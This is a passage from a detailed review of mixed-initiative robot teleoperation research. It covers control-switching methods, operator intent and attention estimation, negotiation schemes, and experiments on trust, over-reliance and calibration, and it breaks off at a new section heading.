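When the software makes slow progress, EMICS gives control to the operator, even if the operator is busy. Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, tried to correct this by using a webcam and a vision program to estimate how far the operator's head had turned left or right. If the operator was facing away from the control screen, the robot stayed in autonomous navigation or switched to it. Otherwise the switcher worked much like EMICS.

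Eight people tried both switchers on a course where the sensor noise overlapped with the puzzles, so the person and the software were impaired at the same time. EMICS gave control to participants while they were looking at a puzzle, which some found frustrating. The switcher with the webcam left the software in control. With the webcam, switches fell from 6.4 to 5.5 per run and correct puzzle answers rose from 7.6 to 8.5, but neither difference was statistically significant. Completion times were almost identical.

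Head direction only roughly indicates attention. An operator facing the screen may be thinking about a puzzle, and a measure of left-right head rotation could miss an operator who looks down to draw on a floor plan.

The webcam also can't prevent the conflict beside the hazard sign, because an operator reading the sign is facing the screen. For that, the switcher needs an estimate of where the operator is trying to go. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition*, derived one from the robot's movements. Their method starts with a list of places the operator might want to inspect. For each place, it measures the angle *φ* between the robot's heading and the place, and the length *l* of the shortest path there, both scaled to between 0 and 1. It then updates the probability that the operator is heading for that place:

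new probability ∝ e^(−*φ*/0.6) × e^(−*l*/0.4) × previous probability.

The method raises the probability of places that are close and straight ahead. Before each update, it adjusts the previous probabilities to allow a 20% chance that the operator has changed goals.

Suppose the list contains only two places, the centre of an office and a hazard sign, and each starts with a probability of 50%. The operator drives towards the sign, for which *φ* and *l* are both 0.1. For the centre they are 0.5 and 0.3. The probability of the sign rises to 76% after one update and levels off at about 90%. If the operator then turns back and the readings swap, the sign's probability drops to 47% after one update and 22% after two. Without the 20% allowance, it would reach nearly 100% and take much longer to fall after the operator turned back.

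The operator can also click on a place to declare an intention. The calculation treats the click as a probability of 95%, which falls to 35% over ten seconds.

Four experienced operators tested the method in simulation, where it identified their goals more accurately than two earlier methods. But it can identify only places on its list as goals. The operators in the Birmingham building were searching for the hazard signs, and in a real search nobody could list the signs' locations in advance. If an operator stopped at an unlisted sign, the method would identify some other place as the goal.

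*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* combined the two ideas in a switcher called HierEMICS. It uses head pose to estimate whether the operator is paying attention and a Bayesian estimate of intent to infer whether they are exploring. Seven rules, ranked by priority, then determine whether to switch. An operator beside a hazard sign would ideally be classed as attentive and exploring, which would favor leaving them in control even though the robot has stopped.

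In an experiment with 13 people, conflicts fell from 9.9 per run with EMICS to 4.8 with HierEMICS. Switches fell from 28 to 16 per run, and collisions from 1.23 to 0.23. Completion time and workload did not change significantly. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.23 for the drop in collisions, which would not be significant. But the test statistic, *Z* = −2.266, corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.023, so the decimal point is probably misplaced and the drop was probably significant.

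These results suggest that some conflicts happen because EMICS lacks information about the operator, but they don't show which information matters. *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach to Operator Intent Recognition* (2023) says intent recognition contributed significantly to reducing conflicts, but the experiment can't confirm this because HierEMICS used estimates of attention and intent together. The webcam alone made little difference in the earlier study, so intent may have mattered more, but a study of eight people could easily have missed a real effect. A direct test would compare HierEMICS with versions that used only one of the two estimates.

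### Switching before progress suffers

EMICS reacts only after the robot has lost speed, when an attentive operator may already have noticed the problem and started to deal with it. Ramesh and colleagues tested a switcher that divides the route into stretches and chooses the driver, human or robot, likely to do better on each.

It compares the drivers by expected "robot health", a score described in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (2022). The score combines several measurements from the robot, using functions that relate each one to the probability of failure. In that paper's experiments, runs with lower average health took longer. For a stretch with hazards *F*, the switcher chooses the level of autonomy *α* with the highest expected health *H*:

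*α** = argmax *H*(*F*, *α*).

The researchers calculated the values of *H* from earlier simulations by averaging the robot's health under each driver for laser noise, uneven terrain and the two together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that health in laser noise averaged 3.1 under the software and 3.4 under a person. The switcher would then give control to the operator when the robot reached the noise, without waiting for it to slow down.

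Fourteen of the 15 participants produced usable data. The experimenter counted 6.4 conflicts per run with EMICS and 2.2 with the predictive switcher, while the operators counted 3.9 and 1.7. Nine participants said they would choose the predictive switcher for a new environment, four had no preference, and one preferred EMICS.

The improvement came with more work for the operator. People drove by hand for 45% of the run with the predictive switcher and 36% with EMICS, and their average response time on the puzzles rose from 7.9 to 10.4 seconds. Neither completion time nor robot health improved significantly.

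In the Birmingham building, Chiou and colleagues blamed conflicts on a mismatch between the operator's purpose and the software's goal. Purposes hidden from the software can't be the only cause, because EMICS still caused several conflicts per run in this experiment, where the experimenter set the goals and there were no signs to inspect.

Judging by the switch counts, the two new switchers seem to have reduced conflict in different ways. Each conflict involves at least two switches, one by the software and one by the operator to reverse it. Subtracting two switches per conflict from the total gives a rough count of the undisputed switches.

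| Switcher | Switches per run | Conflicts per run | Undisputed switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMICS, compared with HierEMICS | 28 | 9.9 | about 8 |
| HierEMICS | 16 | 4.8 | about 6 |
| EMICS, compared with predictive switcher | 13.7 | 6.4 | about 1 |
| Predictive switcher | 11.8 | 2.2 | about 7 |

HierEMICS mostly removed disputed switches and left the others largely unchanged. The predictive switcher replaced disputed switches with ones that operators accepted. This fits one participant's remark that the predictive switcher switched when they would have.

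But the predictive switcher also had better information, so its earlier timing may not explain why those switches were acceptable. The researchers programmed it with the hazards in each stretch, whereas EMICS inferred trouble from the robot's speed. Early switches might be much less popular if they relied on uncertain predictions from camera images of the ground ahead.

The predictive switcher also makes its choice when the robot enters a new stretch. An operator who overrides it can drive undisturbed until the next stretch, whereas EMICS may try to switch again a few seconds later. This difference alone could prevent many repeated conflicts, and limiting EMICS to one switch per stretch would show how many. Ramesh and colleagues recognise that dividing the route into smaller stretches could lead to switches in quick succession and more conflicts.

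### When fewer conflicts are a bad sign

The participant who preferred EMICS said its "silly mistakes" were easy to notice and correct. This person thought the predictive switcher was better overall but might make "smarter mistakes that are harder to detect".

A low conflict count could be a sign of over-reliance. Suppose the software changes the level of automation ten times in a run, and two of those changes are wrong. An alert operator reverses those two, and the experimenter records two conflicts. An operator who accepts every change has no conflicts, and so appears to work better with the software. The count can fall because the software makes fewer mistakes or because the operator catches fewer of them.

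People are more likely to accept a mistaken switch if they can't check the reason for it. EMICS responds when the robot is slow, which the operator can see on the video. The predictive switcher responds to something further along the path, and another participant liked it because it warned of problems "before I even saw them". An operator who can't yet see the problem has to trust the warning, which was reasonable in this experiment because the researchers had entered the hazards correctly.

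The slower puzzle answers suggest that these operators weren't simply neglecting the robot, though driving more may also have slowed them. A better check would be to enter some hazards incorrectly and record how often people reversed the resulting switches. Good operators should have more conflicts over wrong switches than over correct ones.

The webcam could also hide over-reliance. If the software keeps control when the operator looks away, an operator who stops watching the robot will face fewer unwanted handovers and have less reason to override.

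### Letting either side refuse

EMICS and the operator can each take control without the other's agreement. Chiou and colleagues suggested replacing these overrides with a negotiation, in which the operator could refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre and the software could insist in a critical situation. *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (Rothfuß, 2022) describes such a system, built and tested with the Birmingham laboratory.

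Either the operator or the software can propose a switch. If the other disagrees, a display shows both choices and the time left to resolve the disagreement, up to four seconds. The operator responds with two buttons on the joypad, and the software responds by comparing the utility of each level of autonomy. The current level has a utility of 1 − *g*, where *g* is EMICS's speed error scaled to between 0 and 1, and the other level has a fixed utility of 0.8, so the software favours switching once *g* is above 0.2.

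The software becomes more willing to concede as time passes. If *d* is the difference between the two utilities, it gives way after

*t* = 4 × *d*^*ε* seconds,

where *ε* sets how readily it concedes. For illustration, take *ε* to be 1. When the operator stops beside a hazard sign, *g* is 1, the utilities are 0 and 0.8, and the software holds out for 3.2 seconds before leaving the operator in control. If the error is only 0.5, it gives way after 1.2 seconds.

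An operator who wants to take over also has to negotiate with the software. If the software is driving perfectly, the utilities are 1 and 0.8, so it hands over control after 0.8 seconds. At 0.4 m/s, the top speed of the robot in the EMICS experiments, the robot would travel 32 centimetres in that time. If the software is driving badly, it hands over control at once.

With these utilities, *d* is at most 0.8, so the software always gives way before the deadline if the operator holds out, whatever the value of *ε*. Chiou and colleagues intended the software to be able to insist in critical situations, but under this scheme it can only object.

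Ten experienced operators drove a simulated robot through a search area, once with EMICS and once with the negotiating version, in varying order. They had to leave the software's route to find red balls placed around two victims. In those areas, the video showed some obstacles that the robot could not detect. Elsewhere on the course, operators faced sensor noise or had to add a series of three-digit numbers.

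Collisions fell from 1.8 per run with EMICS to 0.8 with negotiation. Seven participants had fewer collisions with negotiation, three had the same number, and none had more. Rothfuß doesn't report significance tests, but a sign test on these individual results gives a *p*-value of about 0.016, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The other improvements are less certain. Average workload fell from 51.7 to 38.8, but one person's rating dropped by 47 points while another's rose by 28. A paired *t*-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. Average time fell from 238 to 231 seconds, which could easily be chance.

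Operators and software disagreed almost as often as before, with 8.7 conflicts per run under EMICS and 7.1 negotiations that settled what would otherwise have been conflicts. The main change was that control no longer passed back and forth during a disagreement. Eight of the ten participants found EMICS more intrusive, but some tired of explaining themselves in negotiations. One wanted the robot to recognize that they were looking for the balls, so that they didn't have to state the level of autonomy repeatedly. HierEMICS is designed to address that problem, so it might work well alongside negotiation.

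At least four participants wanted to take control immediately, without negotiating. Others found the display too complicated or worried about missing a negotiation while concentrating on the task. An operator who had collapsed or lost contact would miss every negotiation, so the designer has to decide whether to treat a lack of response as consent.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* gives the two sides unequal rights of refusal. The person can take control without the software's agreement, but control passes to the software only if both agree. The method also weighs whether an override is worth attempting. In its simplest form, the attempt pays off if

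*pD* ≥ *C*,

where *D* is how much human control would reduce the expected cost, *C* is the cost of taking over, including the attention it demands, and *p* is the likelihood that the operator will follow through. If *C* is 2, an operator with *p* = 0.5 should intervene when the saving is at least 4, and one with *p* = 0.8 when it is at least 2.5.

Requiring consent would prevent the unwanted takeover beside the hazard sign, but it would also leave the robot idle if its operator collapsed. The paper treats *p* as a summary of trust, workload and other influences, and leaves matching it to real operators for later work.

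### Did the conflicts cause the collisions?

*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* attributes the collisions with EMICS to conflicts for control. That is plausible, since an operator who is competing for control has less attention for obstacles. But the conflicts and the collisions could also have a common cause, such as a narrow gap. People drive slowly there, which triggers EMICS, and they are also more likely to hit something.

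HierEMICS could also have prevented collisions without preventing conflicts. Most teleoperation collisions in the 2016 maze experiment happened during the puzzles. A switcher that leaves the software driving while the operator looks away would reduce those collisions even if the operator and the software had never been in conflict over control.

Rothfuß provides better evidence because he recorded whether each collision happened during a disagreement.

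| | EMICS | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions during a conflict or negotiation | 12 | 1 |
| Collisions at other times | 6 | 7 |
| Total in ten runs | 18 | 8 |

The entire drop in collisions was in those that happened during disagreements. The operators drove through the same areas with both switchers, so dangerous places alone can't explain the drop.

The timing of collisions also points to conflict as a cause. With EMICS, 12 of the 18 collisions happened during conflicts. If collisions were spread evenly over a run, conflicts would have had to fill two-thirds of the time, which works out to about 18 seconds each for 8.7 conflicts in 238 seconds. Negotiations lasted at most four seconds each, or 28 seconds per run in total. An even spread would put about one of the eight collisions in that time, and one did occur then, so negotiating seems to have been no more dangerous than ordinary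 driving.

These are small numbers, and it can be hard to say exactly when a conflict begins and ends. An observer might also extend a conflict to include a crash that happened just after it.

The course also made conflicts unusually dangerous. Whenever EMICS took over near the red balls, the software might be driving among obstacles it couldn't detect while the operator, who could see them, was trying to get control back. In the Birmingham building, the 12 runs under mixed initiative produced only one collision, despite frequent switching. Conflicts probably cause collisions when the software takes over where it can't drive safely. Elsewhere, they may only waste time and annoy the operator.

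### Giving the operator the information instead

Software can't start a conflict over control if only the operator can switch the level of autonomy. Switching by hand might be enough if the operator had the same information as the software. Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Robot Health Indicator* with a bar like the health bars in video games. It showed the robot's health as a number and changed gradually from green through amber to red as the robot's health fell. Eight people drove a simulated robot with and without the bar, and only they could switch the level of autonomy.

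With the bar, people drove by hand for 65% of the time that the robot was unhealthy, compared with 45% without it. They took about 175 seconds to finish either way, and their overall workload did not change significantly. Their accuracy on the puzzles fell significantly, from 95% to 90%. The bar gave people another thing to watch, although the researchers had expected it to save effort.

The robot was unhealthy for 62% of the run with the bar and 78% without it, but the difference was not significant. People also used the two versions in different arenas. The researchers varied the order of the versions, but differences in terrain could still have affected both the robot's health and how people drove.

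The bar comes close to what Norman wanted from automation because it can show a growing problem before anything fails, but it doesn't show the cause. Participants understood that red meant they should use manual control and green meant they should use autonomy, but one found amber confusing because it didn't indicate what to do. Three thought the colours sometimes failed to match the robot's condition. Before anyone explained the bar, one person thought it was a timer.

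Operators could also come to over-rely on the bar. One participant said that without it they had to "actively use my brain" to notice when the robot needed help. Novices said they responded to the colours more than experienced operators did, and experienced operators tended to want more information. Novices might then be slower to notice if the bar stayed green while the software was lost. The experiment didn't include such a failure.

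Chiou and colleagues had suggested that software should also give the operator the reason for each switch. None of the comparisons with EMICS tested this by giving some operators a reason and others only an announcement of the switch.

Recent work on blended control has focused on showing the operator what goal the software has inferred. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes two displays. One draws a box around the most likely target, and the other marks every candidate and shows the software's confidence in each. The second display would let an operator see when no candidate stood out, but it also adds more to read, which was a problem with both the health bar and the negotiation display.

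*A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) describes a system that shows the robot's intended path on the map. Participants searched with a real robot and were asked whether they felt in control, but that question doesn't measure whether they knew who was driving.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses the robot's movement to reveal the inferred goal, so the operator doesn't need another display. In a simulation with 20 people, the researchers paused the robot halfway and asked participants which of two goals it had inferred, so they could mark each answer right or wrong. Researchers could test explanations in a similar way by pausing the robot just after a switch in control and asking the operator why control had changed and what would make it change back.

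## Experiments that make automation unreliable to test trust

To find out whether an operator would catch the software failing, an experimenter has to program it to start making mistakes at one point in the run and stop at another, and log who is driving throughout. An operator who leaves the software in control while it is making mistakes is over-relying on it, regardless of how much trust they report afterwards. An operator who keeps driving by hand long after the software has recovered is under-trusting it, provided they could have noticed the recovery. The delay before each switch of control shows how closely the operator's reliance follows changes in what the software can do.

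Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon University ran a series of such experiments with a real robot. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) reported the first in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*. Yanco, Desai and colleagues (2016) described the method and the later experiments in *Methods for Developing Trust Models for Intelligent Systems*.

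### A slalom with planned wrong turns

Participants drove the robot remotely around five boxes in a hallway. The robot was about 0.7 metres wide and the gap on either side of a box was 0.9 metres, so participants steering by hand had roughly 10 centimetres to spare on each side of the robot. Labels on the boxes showed whether to go left, go right or make a U-turn. On each run of about 61 metres, participants also had to look for four victims and respond to temperature and carbon dioxide gauges.

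The operator could switch between two modes at any time. In the fully autonomous mode, the robot ignored the operator's input and followed its own path. In the robot-assisted mode, the operator did much of the steering and could easily override the robot's movements. This mode is closer to blended control than to teleoperation, so the operator never had sole control in these experiments.

The robot followed stored waypoints because it couldn't read the barcodes on the boxes consistently, but the researchers told participants that it read them and might misread some. The apparent misreadings were wrong turns that the researchers had planned. The screen showed the direction the robot had supposedly read, so an attentive operator could compare it with the label on the video and take over before the robot turned. The label became legible about 0.9 metres away, which at the robot's top speed of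 0.12 m/s left the operator at most seven or eight seconds.

Every participant's first run was free of failures. Four more runs followed in varying order. One had no failures, and the other three had failures over about a third of the course, either early, in the middle or late. Even the early failures came after a reliable start. The best policy was to use the autonomous mode except on the stretches where it failed, or about 75% of the time over the four runs.

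Participants could earn up to $30, depending partly on their score and time. They lost 20 of 100 points for each box they passed on the wrong side, so three such errors in one run ruled out the bonus for speed. Without these penalties, participants would have had little reason to leave the easier mode.

Obstacle avoidance kept the robot from hitting anything in the autonomous mode. Operators who stayed in that mode too long made wrong turns, while those who left it risked hitting a box. On this course, wrong turns are therefore a better measure of over-reliance than hits.

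### Which way people switched

Later accounts disagree about what participants did when the robot became unreliable. In their 2021 trust study, Chiou and colleagues state that people switched to autonomy when the assistance became less reliable. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012), who were part of the original team, write in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* that the autonomous mode was the one that failed, and that the researchers expected people to leave it for the assisted mode. Chiou and colleagues also state that people took longer to return to autonomy after it recovered than they had taken to leave it, which makes sense only if the original team's version is right.

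After each wrong turn, the robot gave a spoken warning that included a running total and the penalty. Kaniarasu and colleagues counted how many switches followed a warning.

| When the failures came | Switches after a warning | Other switches |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 11 | 114 |
| Middle | 17 | 164 |
| Late | 11 | 83 |

About 90% of the 400 switches came without a prior warning. This could be a good sign, since an operator who noticed a misread label in time would take over before there was anything to warn about. It could also mean that most switches were unrelated to the failures. Distinguishing these explanations would require counting the switches made on the failing stretches separately.

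The evidence on reaction times is also mixed. In the 2012 analysis, people took twice as long to leave autonomy when failures came in the middle of the run as when they came early. Kaniarasu and colleagues looked only at switches that followed a warning and found the longest delays with early failures. They took this to mean that people are slow to recognise a failure near the start. But their label for the slow group, "Auto-B", could refer to switches into autonomy, in which case people were slow to hand control back to the robot.

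People who let more warnings go by before switching trusted the robot less (correlation −0.40) but spent more time in the autonomous mode (0.42). That looks like over-reliance without trust. The researchers suggest that people facing repeated failures couldn't tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settled for the easier mode. A simpler explanation may be that staying in a failing mode produces more warnings, which give people a reason to distrust the robot. The analysis also leaves out anyone who heard every warning and never took over, the clearest case of over-reliance, because it covers only people who switched after a warning.

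### When the failure comes

In the first experiment, participants rated their trust after each run. According to Lewis, Sycara and Walker, who review the series in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, trust fell most when the failures came in the middle or last part of the run.

Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust during the run instead. They dropped the gauges and asked participants every 25 seconds whether their trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same. They plotted the answers and took the area under the curve. On this measure, early failures reduced trust more than the end-of-run ratings had shown.

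An invented example shows why the two measures can disagree. Score each "increased" as +1 and each "decreased" as −1, and keep a running total over ten answers. An operator who meets early failures might go

−1, −2, −3, −3, −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 0.

The total returns to zero by the end, so a final rating would show no loss, but the values add up to −15. If the same three decreases come last, the final total is −3 and the values add up to only −6. Trust fell by the same amount both times, but the late failure looks worse when measured by the final rating, and the early one looks worse when measured by the area.

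The area under the trust curve can't by itself establish that early failures are more harmful, because trust lost early lowers the area for longer. Yanco and colleagues make a stronger claim, that early failures reduce trust more immediately and also slow its recovery. A fair test would compare the same number of answers about trust after each failure, but a run ends too soon after a late failure to collect many.

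Desai and colleagues also found that trust in the robot had inertia, as Lee and Moray had found for the pasteurisation plant. Two other experiments are consistent with this. Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found a significant loss of trust after a guiding robot failed once. In research that the U.S. Army describes in *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, people who had seen a robot make one error kept rating it as less reliable even when it made no more, and their ratings improved only slowly.

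Even a perfectly calibrated operator would lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, so slow recovery isn't necessarily a mistake. In the earlier example, the software clears 95% of narrow passages with clean sensors and 60% with noisy ones. If an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the sensors are noisy and the robot then fails once, the operator should raise that estimate to 47%, because a failure is eight times as likely with noisy sensors. A success is weaker evidence because it is common in both conditions, so it takes five in a row to bring the estimate back below 10%.

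Real operators probably don't weigh evidence this carefully. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), an experiment in virtual reality, found that people judged a robot's reliability before they had seen enough evidence to do so. In a regression analysis of the first slalom experiment, people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. An operator who clips a box while steering may therefore rate the robot lower, even though the robot did nothing wrong.

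### Showing how confident the robot is

In the 2013 experiment, participants who saw an indicator of the robot's confidence in its readings chose between modes better, made fewer wrong turns, hit fewer obstacles and finished sooner than those who didn't see it. They also switched modes more often and reported a higher workload. The health bar tested in Birmingham had a similar effect on whether the person or the robot drove.

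The indicator did not increase trust. A summary of the team's research grant on Grantome lists as a finding that status feedback can improve trust, but the team's chapter contradicts this. Yanco and colleagues suspect that trust didn't rise because the indicator never explained why the robot misread a label. Knowing that the robot had trouble reading labels at certain angles, for example, might have helped. The indicator also conveyed mostly bad news, since at best it showed that the robot was working as intended.

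Age may account for part of the benefit. *Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by Yanco, gives a mean age of 37.4 for the 12 people without the indicator and 22.2 for the 16 with it. Elsewhere in the series, Yanco and colleagues found that older operators changed modes less often and were more likely to choose badly, so the younger group might have switched more and chosen better even without the indicator. Age is less likely to explain the higher workload, because the team thought that a reluctance to switch might increase workload for older people.

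In another experiment in the series, reported in *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2013) made it harder for operators to see what was going on around the robot. Operators then used autonomy more, and performance fell even when the automation was reliable. Trust rose, although operators rated the robot's performance lower. They probably depended on the software more because driving by hand had become harder, not because the software had impressed them.

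People scored better at choosing modes when their view was poorer. However, an operator who chose autonomy and never monitored the robot would have been in the right mode about 75% of the time on this course, so a good overall score is possible without any monitoring. Mode choice has to be scored separately on the stretches where the autonomy fails.

The researchers also made the steering easier, expecting people to drive by hand more and choose modes less well as a result. Instead, people chose modes better and made fewer wrong turns. The team suspects that easier steering left people more attention to watch the robot. If so, distracted operators may over-rely on software mainly because they lack attention, and reducing their other work could help more than lowering their trust.

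### Following a robot after it has failed

People may follow a robot's bad directions even when they can easily check them. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2013) had 12 people walk beside a small robot and steer it through a maze of one-way arrows taped to a tarpaulin. A tablet on the robot displayed directions that an experimenter secretly sent. The directions were good on the first and last runs. On the runs between them, the robot recommended a needlessly long route once and led people into a dead end or a loop another time.

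Although the mazes were simple enough to solve without help, five of the six people who met the dead end straight after the good first run followed the directions all the way. Overall, participants ignored only 38 of 514 directions. This figure overstates their obedience, because the experimenter changed the directions to suit the new position after someone left the route.

Trust seemed to dip during the bad runs and recover in the last one, though the dip was not statistically significant. One participant distrusted the robot from the start because they had guessed that the researchers had programmed it to give false directions. Any experiment with planned failures has this problem, since a suspicious participant watches for the trick and so appears less prone to over-reliance than they would be at work.

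Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment with higher apparent stakes, in which a robot led people out of a campus building during a staged fire emergency. The robot had already taken some of them to the waiting room by a roundabout route. Most of this group did not rate it as a bad guide, and even those who did followed it in the emergency. In an earlier simulated version, people were less willing to follow robots that had performed badly. The staged emergency is weaker evidence of over-reliance than the maze, where people could see a better route, because it may be sensible to follow a robot one doubts in an unfamiliar building full of smoke.

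### Handing back the task to keep people alert

If people stop watching automation that works well, having them do the task themselves from time to time might help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Their participants monitored an automated engine-status task in a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions, while doing a tracking task and managing fuel by hand. During the first 40 minutes, every group missed most of the automation's failures.

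In the middle of the second session, one group had to do the engine task by hand for 10 minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard had to do so. For others, the task stayed automated throughout. After the automation resumed, both groups with a manual period caught significantly more of its failures than before.

This is a reason to switch control regardless of who is performing better at the moment. EMICS has no such rule, since it gives the operator control only when the robot makes poor progress. The second group's arrangement is the closer model for an adaptive switcher, but it switched based on how well the person had been monitoring, which EMICS doesn't measure.

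Manual practice also lowers performance while it lasts. In the example of the narrow passages, suppose that noise affects one passage in ten and that an operator who is free to concentrate clears 85% of passages, with or without noise. Suppose also that an inattentive operator takes over in 30% of the noisy passages and a refreshed one in 70%. Working with the software, the inattentive operator clears 92.25% of all passages and the refreshed operator clears 93.25%. During practice, the operator drives everywhere and clears only 85%. Practice therefore lowers the success rate by 7.25 percentage points while it lasts and raises it by 1 point afterwards, so 10 minutes of practice would have to keep the operator alert for more than 72 minutes to produce a net benefit. The flight experiment could track the benefit for only 40 minutes. Practice would produce a net benefit sooner if failures were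 more frequent, or if missing one could destroy the robot.

There are other reasons to doubt that the result applies to robots. The Birmingham runs lasted about five minutes, much less than the flight participants had spent with the automation before their manual period, and the Birmingham operators already drove by hand every few minutes. A robot operator who takes over also has to work out where the robot is, whereas an engine display looks the same after a handover. A robot that handed over control just to keep its operator alert might well start a conflict, because nothing would seem wrong.

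*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* compared letting the operator switch control of a robot with letting the software do it, while operators also did a secondary task. Software switching was more efficient and reduced workload, but it left operators less aware of the situation. Occasionally being given control evidently did not make up for the awareness they lost by not having to decide when to take it. It is an open question whether a longer manual period would have helped.

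### Trust that rises while the robot stays the same

In 2021, Chiou and colleagues tracked the trust of 20 people over five trials without changing the robot's reliability. Average trust rose from 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5 among the ten people under mixed-initiative control.

This rise does not show that trust became better calibrated. The software drove about equally well in the first and last trials, so the two ratings can't both have matched its performance. People may have trusted it too little at first, or too much at the end. The questionnaire provides no way to determine what rating the software deserved, and an average of 4.9 left almost no room for trust to rise further. To test calibration, the researchers could have given one group a worse navigator and checked whether its trust settled at a lower level.

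The score also averages ratings of two different statements, that the robot did the right thing at the right time and that its performance contributed to the team's success. An operator could agree with the second and still not trust the robot in a doorway. The researchers point out that the score doesn't separate trust in the robot's driving from trust in its decisions to switch control, though an operator might have one without the other.

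Confidence rose too. The questionnaire measured "self-trust" with two similar statements about the operator's own performance.

| Group and trial | Trust in robot | Self-trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed initiative, first trial | 4.60 | 3.75 | 0.85 |
| Mixed initiative, last trial | 4.90 | 4.50 | 0.40 |
| Human initiative, first trial | 4.35 | 4.15 | 0.20 |
| Human initiative, last trial | 4.55 | 4.70 | −0.15 |

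The human-initiative group left the software in control for about 80% of the time on average over the five trials. If people choose a driver by comparing their trust in the software with their confidence in themselves, that group should have ended up slightly preferring manual control, and both groups should have become less inclined to use the software even as their trust in it rose. The two scales may not be comparable point for point, and the puzzles gave people a reason to hand over control whatever they thought of their own driving. Neither group showed a correlation between trust and use of the software, so the rising trust scores don't predict who drove.

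### People who like to be in charge

Some of the variation between operators might come from personality. Psychologists use *locus of control* to describe how far people believe that outcomes depend on their own actions (an internal locus) rather than on luck or other people (an external locus). An operator with a strongly internal locus might find it hard to let software drive.

Chiou and colleagues provide weak evidence for this. They found that a more internal locus of control was associated with lower trust under human initiative, with a correlation of −0.67, but there were only ten people in the group, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.9. They also tested for links with performance, switching and the use of autonomy in both groups, making at least eight comparisons. If no links existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result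 would still be about one in three. Locus of control had no detectable effect on how long people let the software drive.

Chiou and colleagues summarise two studies of blended control with different results. Takayama and colleagues (2011) found that people with an internal locus of control took longer to drive a telepresence robot through an obstacle course than people with an external one. Assistance also seemed to make the most internal drivers worse, but the effect was not significant. Acharya and colleagues (2018) found no difference in performance between people with an average locus and people with a highly internal one. But the highly internal group gave the most commands, and a high percentage of them conflicted with the robot's.

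These findings may be compatible. Takayama's result compares internal with external drivers, whereas Acharya's compares average with highly internal ones, so a difference at the external end of the scale would appear only in Takayama's. Chiou's data can't show whether this is so, because 16 of the 20 participants scored as highly internal and none as external. The three studies also used different questionnaires. For the design of a switcher, Acharya's count of conflicts may matter more than either result on performance, since it suggests that some operators would conflict with the software more than others even if its decisions were equally good.

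### Models of changing reliance

A model of reliance has to explain why people take over late and hand back later still. Lewis and colleagues describe one approach, based on a psychological theory of how preferences build up over time called decision field theory. The operator's preference for the software, *P*, moves gradually towards the difference between trust, *T*, and self-confidence, *C*. Leaving out random variation, a simple version is

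*P*_k = (1 − *s*)*P*_(k−1) + *s*(*T* − *C*),

where *s* sets how fast the preference changes. The operator hands over control when *P* rises above a threshold, and takes it back when *P* falls below the negative of that threshold.

If *s* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1, and *T* − *C* drops from 0.3 to −0.3 when the software starts to fail, the operator takes over after five steps. If the failure lasts long enough, *P* settles near −0.3. After the software recovers, *T* − *C* may rise only to 0.15, because an operator who is driving by hand sees little of what the software can do. The operator then takes ten steps to hand control back. If *T* − *C* rises only to 0.08, *P* never reaches the threshold and the operator drives by hand permanently. The same equation therefore produces brief over-reliance when the software fails and lasting under-trust afterwards.

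Models like this can fit recorded behaviour closely. Lewis and colleagues cite one that matched data on the control of robot teams to within 2.3%. Fitting old data is easier than predicting correctly, as Jeevanandam and Jain's driving model showed. Their 2025 experiment also can't show how people respond to failure, because the car never made an error. The recordings contain unnecessary takeovers but no missed or late ones. Repeating the experiment with a few planned errors would show whether the drivers predicted to keep using the automation are also the ones who fail to take over in time.

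Another driving model described by Lewis and colleagues is meant to recognise over-reliance directly from the car's position and speed, the driver's gaze and the position of the driver's foot. Foot position is useful because it can show whether a driver is ready to brake even while the automation works perfectly. A robot's joypad could provide a similar signal if it sensed whether the operator's thumb was on the stick.

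Some researchers want the robot itself to use estimates of trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot arm clearing a table inferred its partner's trust from the partner's behaviour and used that estimate to plan its actions. It moved low-risk objects first to build trust, and sometimes failed on purpose to keep people from trusting it with things it couldn't handle. The researchers tested the model with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot, and report that adjusting trust this way improved the team's performance.

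Deliberate failures are riskier with a mobile robot, because a wrong turn in a damaged building may be hard to undo. The slalom results also suggest that a deliberate failure could lower people's reported trust without making them any quicker to take over, if they blame themselves for the robot's mistakes or keep using autonomy after several warnings.

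## Experiments comparing switching with continuous shared control

In the closest comparison so far, people drove about equally well with switching and with blended control. Blended control has no handover, where much of the trouble with switching starts, but its users can still end up struggling against the software.

In 2025, Kalliokoski and colleagues compared switching with continuous shared control on a simulated telepresence robot, which lets a remote user look around through its camera. In their form of shared control, the user shifts the planned route sideways and the software does all the driving, so the system doesn't average two commands.

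### Moving the route

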